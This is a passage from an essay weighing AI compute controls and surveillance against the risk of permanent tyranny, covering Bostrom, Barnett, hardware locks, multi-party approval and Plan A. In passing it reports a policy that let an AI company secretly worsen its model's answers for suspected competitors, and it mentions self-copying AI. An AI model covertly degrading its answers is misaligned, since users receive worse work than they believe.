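He therefore describes what effective policing might look like. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings, and officers look at anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Combined with a world authority that could make every state take part, such policing would protect against most of the vulnerabilities in the table.

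Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

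Bostrom gives two reasons why the risk might still be worth taking. Governments could not build a reliable system within days of discovering a black ball, so it would have to exist beforehand. If they didn't build one carefully in a calm period, they might build a worse one in a panic. He doesn't claim that these reasons outweigh the dangers. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that critics often miss this, pointing out that Bostrom calls it unacceptable for any state to lack continuous surveillance only in one imagined case, where a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions.

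### Replies to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He agreed that people should look for new advantages of governance, but wanted them to look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, because nobody had shown him data with such a trend. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are and had not found a strong trend either. The AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons scored about the same per dollar.

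The missing trend is good evidence against the claim that the danger is visibly rising, but weak evidence about inventions nobody has made yet. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand, with a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Fire would be almost unknown there, and its inhabitants would have no record of growing danger. Once their chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, anyone could start a fire that burned across the planet. Nielsen does not claim that Earth is like this. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such discoveries are extremely unlikely, and thinks people's beliefs about AI risk depend heavily on where their views fall between the two.

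*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* offers the most detailed defence of unrestricted progress. Its central claim is that dangerous technologies have antidotes. For instance, vaccines and protective equipment can counter an engineered virus without anyone watching every laboratory. If each danger has at least one antidote, wider and faster research makes people more likely to find it in time.

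The benefit of wider research can be small, however. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together about 9% of the time, so the chance that the black ball comes first falls only from 50% to about 45%. Faster research also shortens the wait between the danger and the antidote, which helps with a technology like nuclear weapons, where the risk builds up over years. It would not help if the harm came as soon as the technology did. For a superintelligent AI, the antidote would presumably be a reliable way to align it, which would have to exist before the AI did.

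The essay is more convincing about badly aimed bans. Bostrom would discourage research into cheap laser enrichment of uranium, but the essay points out that companies such as GE and Hitachi, which would use the method for power stations, are much more likely to obey a ban than North Korea or Iran. A careless ban can also hold back antidotes, and a mistake by a world regulator would be hard to correct because nobody elsewhere could continue the research.

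In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if Ćirković is right, harsh control would remove less danger than its designers expect. He would rather map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them, and work to limit totalitarian movements.

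Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the idea that anybody can protect "humanity" as a single body. Whoever claims to do so also decides what threatens it and which emergency measures are justified, and may be pursuing the interests of the most powerful states. MIRI's draft treaty, with its small council led by the United States and China, is open to this objection. The objection is a reason to expect that those who ran the controls would favour themselves, though it does not make AI less dangerous.

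### Is the window closing?

Governments that doubt the danger could simply wait and impose control later if AI turned out to need it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that by then they might be unable to. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and takes its draft treaty as his model of control. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse:

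- continued improvement in algorithms
- new methods that need much less compute to train AI
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI systems that can survive and copy themselves without human help

He defines a dangerous model broadly, including any model that could substantially help to build a more harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a government promised to delete a dangerous model, its rivals could not reliably check that it had deleted every copy.

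Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one chip after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or after less than three years at the faster rate. Neither rate is certain to last that long, and the estimates differ so widely that it is very unclear when data-centre controls would stop working.

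Barnett wants governments to find out where existing chips are and to require that new ones work only if their location is verified. He would keep chip manufacturing concentrated, encourage small users to rent computing instead of buying chips, and make AI companies report on their systems' abilities. He says these steps would cost relatively little and would let a government halt AI later, though they would not halt it themselves.

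This is a strong argument for acting early, even for someone who cares mainly about liberty. A government that acts while dangerous AI still needs a large data centre has to supervise a few companies, whereas one that waits may have to search private homes. But early control of chips keeps enforcement narrow only if algorithms stop improving. Barnett accepts that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well.

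His measures also look riskier to someone who fears the state more than AI. Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same equipment as stopping it. A government that built the equipment for a modest purpose would have most of what it needed for a drastic one, as with Bostrom's standby surveillance system. Encouraging small users to rent computing power would also leave more of the world's supply under the control of a few large companies.

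### Power without government control

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a 2026 essay in favour of open research, warns that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work on the most advanced AI. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, which universities cannot afford. The essay cites a policy under which Anthropic could secretly make its AI's answers worse when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

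Barnett expects AI companies to use their growing wealth to lobby against restraint, and perhaps to use their AI systems to influence public opinion. The coups that Forethought describes could also happen without chip controls, and a government could take over a company that had already gathered most of the country's computing. Permanent tyranny is therefore a risk even without control, and monitoring might lower that risk.

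This does not mean that governments should take charge. The essay blames part of the concentration on safety arguments that favour restricted access. It proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons, where scientists from many institutions would have enough computing to study frontier AI. More independent researchers would probably find more faults, but the commons would need a rule on publishing the weights of dangerous models and someone to enforce it.

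### The case against draconian control

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that advocates of a slowdown often leave out the risk created by the method of slowing down. They compare only a large risk of extinction with a delay that hardly matters over the whole future. Whoever controlled the world's compute would have enormous power, and at a time when several democracies are weakening, rulers might use it to make their position permanent. The essay's author, who helped advise the US government on AI chip export controls, thinks severe control would probably add more risk than it removed, but gives no numbers.

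Supporters of control often point to uranium, which governments have restricted for decades without creating a police state. The essay argues that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power station and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so close control of them would intrude on the people who rely on them. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would detect dangerous uses without invading other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

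That conclusion weakens the case for controlling how people use AI more than the case for limiting training. MIRI's experiments suggest that inspectors could recognise training without reading any data. Barnett would leave people free to run existing models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. Once a dangerous model existed, though, he would want inspectors to detect forbidden uses or check that chips ran only approved models. According to the essay, nobody can detect forbidden uses without invading privacy. Checking for approved models might reveal less about each user, but it would give officials a say over which AI anyone could run.

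The essay supports some export controls and identity checks on chip buyers, and objects mainly to control over all the world's compute.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University proposed a different approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They therefore argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, preparing to limit the harm from AI no matter who has it, for example by strengthening computer security. They also argue that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

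Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wants inventors to speed up work on technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, especially those that don't require a central authority. Nielsen notes that this overlaps with Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. But he thinks neither man solves the problem that companies produce too little clean air and network security because these also protect people who haven't paid for them. Nielsen suggests that governments might tax AI companies for the harm their systems cause.

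In January 2025 Buterin wrote that if softer measures such as legal liability were not enough, he would favour an ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. His design would make it impractical to let one industrial AI chip keep running without letting all of them run, so a government could not use a shutdown to favour its friends, though it could still stop everyone by mistake.

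Resilience works best against dangers that society can survive, such as fraud, hacking and disease outbreaks. It protects much less well if one AI system can outwit all the defenders at once. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such a system is likely, while Barnett thinks it may come soon, so most of their disagreement over policy comes from different forecasts.

### A simple comparison

Four quantities are enough to compare the two risks. Let *a* be the probability of an AI catastrophe without control, and *r* the share of that risk that control removes. Let *b* be the probability of permanent tyranny without control, and *t* the probability with it. If the two outcomes exclude each other and are equally bad, the totals are:

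risk without control = *a* + *b*

risk with control = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *t*

Control lowers the total risk if:

*t* < *r* × *a* + *b*

Suppose *a* is 10%, *r* is 0.5 and *b* is 4%. Control then removes five percentage points of AI risk, so it lowers the total risk if it adds less than five points of lock-in risk, that is, if *t* is below 9%. The other rows of the table vary these invented numbers.

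| Invented case | *a* | *r* | *b* | *t* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 0.5 | 4% | 9% |
| Uncontrolled AI is much safer | 1% | 0.5 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Control hardly works | 10% | 0.1 | 4% | 5% |
| Tyranny is unlikely without control | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| All three of these changes together | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Uncontrolled AI is extremely dangerous and control works well | 50% | 0.8 | 4% | 44% |

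If *t* were 6%, control would be worthwhile only in the first and last cases. Supporters and opponents could therefore agree on how likely control is to end in tyranny and still reach opposite conclusions.

People who worry about control may easily set *b* too low by overlooking Bostrom's point about panic and assuming that a world without control would stay that way. If there were a 40% chance that an AI disaster led governments to rush into emergency control, and a 10% chance that such control became a permanent tyranny, this alone would make *b* 4%. Supporters of control can set *a* too high by assuming that nobody would do anything else about AI. If resilience measures cut *a* from 10% to 6%, the limit on *t* would fall from 9% to 7%.

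### When the outcomes are not equally bad

The essay on draconian measures suggests that a permanent tyranny could be worse than having no future, because it might involve vast suffering. Others would prefer almost any survival to extinction. Let *w* be how bad permanent tyranny is compared with an AI catastrophe. The condition becomes:

*t* < *b* + (*r* × *a*) ÷ *w*

With the starting numbers, the limit on *t* is 14% if tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe, and 6.5% if it is twice as bad. If it is ten times as bad, the limit is 4.5%, so control can add at most half a percentage point of lock-in risk. Someone who thinks tyranny is far worse than extinction should accept only controls that lower the chance of tyranny or hardly raise it.

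The kind of catastrophe also matters, because Bostrom's threshold includes disasters from which civilisation would recover. If control prevented only disasters of this kind, each a tenth as bad as a permanent tyranny, the limit would again be 4.5%. His argument can therefore justify much inconvenience and lost privacy more easily than a serious risk of permanent tyranny.

### When control only delays the danger

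If control held back dangerous AI for ten years and the whole danger then returned, control would have removed none of the risk, so *r* would be zero and the limit on *t* would fall to *b*. The ordinary risk of tyranny would also return, so *t* would have to include both that risk and any created by the years of control. Delay alone would therefore usually raise total existential risk slightly, though ten more years of life for billions of people would still have value.

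Delay reduces existential risk if people use the time well. If ten years of alignment research permanently removed two-fifths of the danger, *r* would be 0.4 and the limit on *t* would be 8%. But each extra year gives officials another chance to abuse the system. If control added 0.3 percentage points of lock-in risk every year, it would cancel the five-point gain in the starting example after about 17 years. At that rate, a ten-year slowdown would add three points of risk and a thirty-year halt would add nine.

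Barnett's proposal to keep the option of control open is a middle course between imposing control now and doing nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that uncontrolled AI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it carries none. The average risk is then 10%. Full control halves this risk but adds eight percentage points of lock-in risk. The standby equipment adds half a percentage point whether or not anyone uses it.

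- Imposing full control now removes five points of risk on average and adds at least eight, so it makes matters worse.
- Building the equipment and using it only if AI proves dangerous gives a gain of 20% × (25 − 8) − 0.5, or 2.9 points.

The gain depends on governments recognising the danger in time. If they recognised only half of the dangerous cases and imposed control in a fifth of the harmless ones, there would be no gain. Barnett says that nobody has reliable warning signs for the point of no return. He argues that this makes waiting unsafe, but it also makes governments more likely to impose full control unnecessarily.

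### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of the disagreement between these authors is about facts, even when it sounds moral. The factual questions include how dangerous AI will be, whether chip controls would still work after ten years of better algorithms, how often officials would abuse them, and whether inspectors could find dangerous uses without reading everyone's data. Some of the answers may come too late to be useful, but engineers can study the last question now. Demonstrating such an inspection method would remove one of the main objections in the essay on draconian measures.

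The weight *w* depends mostly on values, but also on predictions about the regime. Two people may agree that a cruel regime would be worse than extinction and a dull one better, and disagree only about which would arise. They may also disagree about whether the regime would last for ever. Anyone who thinks it would probably fall should give it a lower weight, because people would then recover some of the future.

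The formula leaves out other disagreements about values. It omits the liberty people would lose even if control never became tyranny. Some of that loss is almost certain, while the catastrophe might never happen. The formula also treats a tyranny that governments helped to build as no worse than an accident they failed to prevent. Many people would hold a government more responsible for the tyranny, and for that reason might reject a policy that slightly lowered total risk. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would also count the medical advances those people might miss because of a long halt, which hardly matter to someone thinking about the next million years.

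## Safeguards meant to keep control limited

The risk that control ends in tyranny depends partly on how governments design it. Laws can limit how officials use a chip register or a remote switch, and engineers can build some limits into the hardware. Each safeguard addresses a particular kind of failure but not others.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control limited to data-centre AI chips | Spread of control to personal computers | Abuse of the data centres themselves |
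| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | Routine renewal |
| Judicial review | Use of a power outside the law | Damage before a court rules, and laws that permit the abuse |
| Published decisions | Secret favours or retaliation | Abuse that officials don't bother to hide |
| Approval by several bodies | One official or agency acting alone | Collusion and shared pressure |
| Checks that do not reveal content | Surveillance through inspections | Improper questions |
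| Several competing jurisdictions | A regime with no rival | Each government's treatment of its own citizens |
| Wide access to capable AI | Opponents with no AI of their own | Access that a government can cut off |

### Limits written into law

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and should use methods that protect privacy. They should control chips only to prevent harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and should review the controls at least once a year. Finally, the law should limit the controls a regulator may use and the information it may demand, and provide for court review, public reports and whistleblower protection.

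Limiting controls to data-centre AI chips would leave nearly everyone unaffected at first. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of early 2024, far more than a university laboratory could pay. If phones and laptops contain no lock, a government would have to replace them before it could disable them remotely, so changing the law would not be enough. But the limit is likely to hold only while dangerous AI needs data centres.

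An expiry date is a stronger safeguard than a yearly review because the power ends unless someone renews it. Officials can also turn a review into a formality more easily, as happened with the US president's reports on higher limits for computer exports. Congress several times renewed the law that the NSA used to collect phone records, while the mass collection was still secret. After Snowden exposed the collection, the law's June 2015 expiry date helped to force a reform. When the EU's exemption for scanning messages lapsed, members of the European Parliament used its renewal to exclude encrypted services. Expiry dates seem to help most when outsiders know how officials use a power.

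Sastry and colleagues also recommend inspectors general, officials who investigate abuses from inside the regulator. These officials offer weak protection if the head of government can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the officials.

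Courts are more independent than inspectors, but they might act too late to stop officials from shutting down a company's chips. A law could therefore require a judge to approve any shutdown in advance. In an emergency, officials could act first, but their order would lapse within days unless a judge extended it.

Plan A suggests using courts as a "backstop" in case a regulator does its job badly. Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, objected that this merely reinvents judicial review. That is true, but Plan A would at least give judges more evidence, because companies would have to publish their research. Judges still couldn't help if the law was broad enough to permit the abuse.

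### Chips that obey several parties

Officials can break a law, but hardware might make some abuses physically difficult. Ansari describes a design known as *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, in which a second processor supervises an AI chip. Combined with the shared digital signatures that Sastry and colleagues discuss, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer places a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. It monitors all instructions and data that pass to and from the chip.
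2. The guarantee processor stores the current rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and a public key for each party that shares control.
3. To change a rule, the parties sign the new version with their private keys. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and rejects the change if there are too few.
4. While the chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations and halts any job that breaks a rule.

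No government could then ban political satire on these chips, or switch off a critic's data centre, unless enough of the other parties signed. But if the parties agreed on a bad rule, the guarantee processor would still enforce it.

The parties that share control of the chips could sign each computing job, or only the rules that jobs must follow. Sastry and colleagues consider chips that start a job only after every party has signed it. Each party would then need to know something about the project, which could expose trade secrets, and any party could block it. If the parties signed only the rules, a company could run any lawful job without asking them, but it would be harder to stop a danger that the rules did not foresee.

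Ansari notes that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. An alternative design scatters thousands of small locks across the chip, each checking the licence separately. Ten thousand of them would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. An attacker who defeated one lock would still have to defeat the others, but no single enclosure could protect them all.

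In April 2026 Ansari rated both designs as still needing research. He also thinks engineers should aim for chips that show inspectors when somebody has tampered with them, since complete protection against a determined state is unrealistic. Such chips would let inspectors detect that a government had removed the locks, but they would not stop a government that was willing to be caught.

### How many approvals?

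Suppose that five bodies share control of a shutdown and any three can order it. A hostile group has captured each body with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three bodies out of five, so the probability that the group controls at least three is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

That is much better than the 20% risk from a single body. But the calculation holds only if the bodies fail independently, and real bodies often face the same pressures. One president may appoint all their heads, or a war may make them all unwilling to refuse the army.

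Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which the group has an 80% chance of capturing each body. Otherwise the chance is 13.3%, so the average is still 20%. The table compares the results. Its last column is for honest bodies, each assumed to have an independent 80% chance of recognising a real emergency and approving a shutdown in time.

| Approvals needed | Risk of abuse if the bodies are independent | Risk of abuse with shared pressure | Chance of approving a necessary shutdown |
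|---|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 7.5% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 3.3% | 33% |

Shared pressure almost doubles the risk of abuse when three of the five approvals are enough, and makes it about 100 times as high when all five are needed. A higher threshold still reduces abuse, but by much less than it would if the bodies acted independently. It also makes legitimate action harder. If all five had to agree, even honest bodies would fail to stop a real danger two times out of three.

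These figures apply to chips that run until enough bodies vote to stop them. If chips instead needed licence renewals signed by all five bodies to keep running, one captured body could stop every chip by refusing to sign. The chance that the group has captured at least one body is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If any three signatures were enough to renew, the group would need to capture three bodies, and the risk would fall back to 5.8%. Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that shared control makes it harder for anyone to act alone but gives enormous power to every party with a veto.

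The locks on nuclear weapons, which several authorised people must open together, have been cited as a precedent for shared control. But an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, so the locks protect the government from accidents and disloyal staff without protecting the public from the government. The Clipper chip's split keys had the same weakness. To restrain a government, at least some of the bodies that share control must be independent of it, such as a court, an opposition-led committee of parliament or another country.

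### Proving a fact without revealing the data

Approval by several bodies does not protect privacy if inspectors can read everything that passes through a data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a much less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. If an operator were secretly using 10% of the chips it had declared idle, 30 challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of them, but if it were using 1%, the chance would be only 26%. The method can't distinguish a forbidden job from a lawful one, so it suits chips that should be idle.

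A *zero-knowledge proof* could establish more. It shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. A regulator might use one to check the size of a training run in four steps:

1. Trusted equipment records what the chips do and publishes a short digital fingerprint of the record. Any later change to the record would alter the fingerprint.
2. The regulator and the company agree on a test, such as whether the run used fewer than 10^24 operations.
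3. A program inside the data centre applies the test to the record. It produces the answer and a mathematical proof that the answer is correct for the record with that fingerprint.
4. The regulator checks the proof and learns "yes" or "no", but nothing about the model, the training data or the users.

The proof is only as reliable as the equipment that made the record, since an operator who kept some chips off the record could still pass. Arms control has a precedent in "information barriers", which engineers have developed to confirm a few facts about a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. For AI, Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. Sastry and colleagues were also cautious in 2024, writing that new technology "could" provide a one-bit answer if it proved feasible and secure.

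Limiting answers to "yes" or "no" does not limit what a government can ask. By asking whether each of 100 million users had criticised the president, it could compile a complete list of critics from one bit of information per person. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one person among a million. The parties that share control would therefore also have to approve the list of permitted questions. A narrow question is easier to write about the size of a training run than about whether somebody's use of AI is dangerous.

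In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed using AI for such checks on citizens. People would keep their own data, and the government would send in an AI auditor to answer one question, such as whether the owner is a terrorist. The auditor would then delete itself. The interviewer asked whether a president who wanted to be a dictator would get around this. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a lot of data and that his proposal would limit what they could do with it. He accepted that officials might cite the limits as a reason to collect more, but did not think this was a good argument against the limits. His answer is reasonable for a government that obeys the limits, but it does not explain who would stop a government that ignored them.

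### Plan A's answer on concentration of power

Kokotajlo expects most power to come eventually from controlling AI systems, because they will run the economy and the armed forces. Plan A therefore aims for many companies in several countries to have AI of roughly equal ability, with no single global regulator.

Even with equal ability, "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could still form an oligarchy, which is one reason the plan makes companies publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredient list on food, which lets people check a company's claim that its product is healthy. If a president secretly ordered AI companies to make their systems loyal to him in a constitutional crisis, independent experts could look for evidence in the published training process. Customers' conversations would remain private, although the plan promises zero data retention for only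 a small part of the world's computing.

Publishing algorithms has drawbacks. Kokotajlo admits that sharing them with China is "a serious concession", and hidden projects could use them too. Krier argues that forced disclosure would also discourage companies from looking for better algorithms. The AI Futures Project agrees but considers this an advantage, because a discovery is impossible to take back and hard to keep from secret projects.

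If publication is politically impossible, Kokotajlo would accept several independent auditors with access to the underlying records. He thinks this would be much better than nothing. But the public would have to trust the auditors to be competent and to resist corruption by companies and governments. The auditors also could not discuss what they saw with outside experts.

The plan also includes measures to give citizens more power. Governments would cap the growth of compute and robots and use the proceeds to pay everyone a dividend. People would have honest AI advisers to help them judge politicians, and the US and China could agree to ban AI that is extremely good at persuasion. The dividend would spread wealth beyond the AI companies. But if few people had jobs, most would depend on a payment that the state could withhold.

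Some of these tools would help whoever got to use them. In the scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to prove their honesty. Kokotajlo says rulers could instead have tested their staff to find potential whistleblowers while refusing to be tested themselves. He would still allow the technology, because a ban might leave it in the hands of a secret government project.

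Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think full transparency would be enough to stop a president from becoming a dictator. He regards equal access and publication as the most important measures, but not as a complete solution. He claims that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives his team considered, but not less concentrated than it is today. His team puts the chance that governments will adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

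### What would survive a hostile government?

The people who run a system of control can often remove its safeguards. In a LessWrong discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project said the team "really truly" cares about concentration of power, but conceded that various earlier safety proposals would have greatly concentrated power. The designers' good intentions would matter little once other people ran the system, because those people would gain from keeping the controls and dropping the protections. If a hostile president took office the day after the system was complete, the safeguards would differ in whose cooperation he needed to remove them.

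A president could remove several of these safeguards almost alone. He could stop publishing decisions, appoint loyal people to advisory boards, dismiss the inspectors, and order companies to keep records of conversations in the name of national security. These safeguards depend on goodwill, or at least on a president's fear of the political consequences. They are still useful under an ordinary government because they help to expose mistakes and minor abuses.

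Laws on scope, expiry dates and judicial review would last longer, because the president would have to win over the legislature, defeat the courts or defy them openly. Expiry dates would constrain him most, since he would need a vote just to keep the powers he had. All three depend on officials who obey the law even when he tells them not to. If AI systems that obeyed only him had replaced those officials, the laws would offer little protection.

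Safeguards outside the country would be the hardest for a leader to remove. If a foreign body had to approve new rules for the chips, he could not forge its signature, nor could he send his police into a data centre in another country. They could still enter data centres at home, and his engineers might eventually break the locks on the chips or make new chips without locks. That work would take time, and foreign inspectors would probably notice it.

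Foreign governments would also have to care, and they would have little reason to if a tyrant spied only on his own citizens. Belfield's proposal could give outsiders more influence. An international agency would monitor national regulators, and states without certified safety rules could not import advanced chips. The agreement could also make privacy and court review conditions of certification. The agency could then punish a tyrant, but it would also decide which countries could have advanced AI, which would bring it closer to the world authority that Bryan Caplan feared. It could do little to a country that made its own chips.

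Wide access to AI protects people from a hostile government only if the government can't cut it off. Under Plan A, the public would use the best models through companies' data centres, and the president could order domestic companies to refuse his opponents. Companies abroad could keep serving them unless he blocked the connection. Copies of open-weight models on private computers would be a more durable safeguard because nobody can recall them, but Plan A would ban new open-weight models for the same reason. As a compromise, governments could allow the release of older models' weights once defences against their misuse were good enough, though the president's opponents would then have weaker AI than he did.

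The hardware safeguards may also arrive late. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment for checking data centres would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Secure chips would take longer. Ansari cites a timetable for secure meters on which work that began in April 2026 would lead to wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A government that shared his forecast and wanted a remote switch by then would have to build a cruder one, and for several years the limits on using the switch would exist mainly in law.
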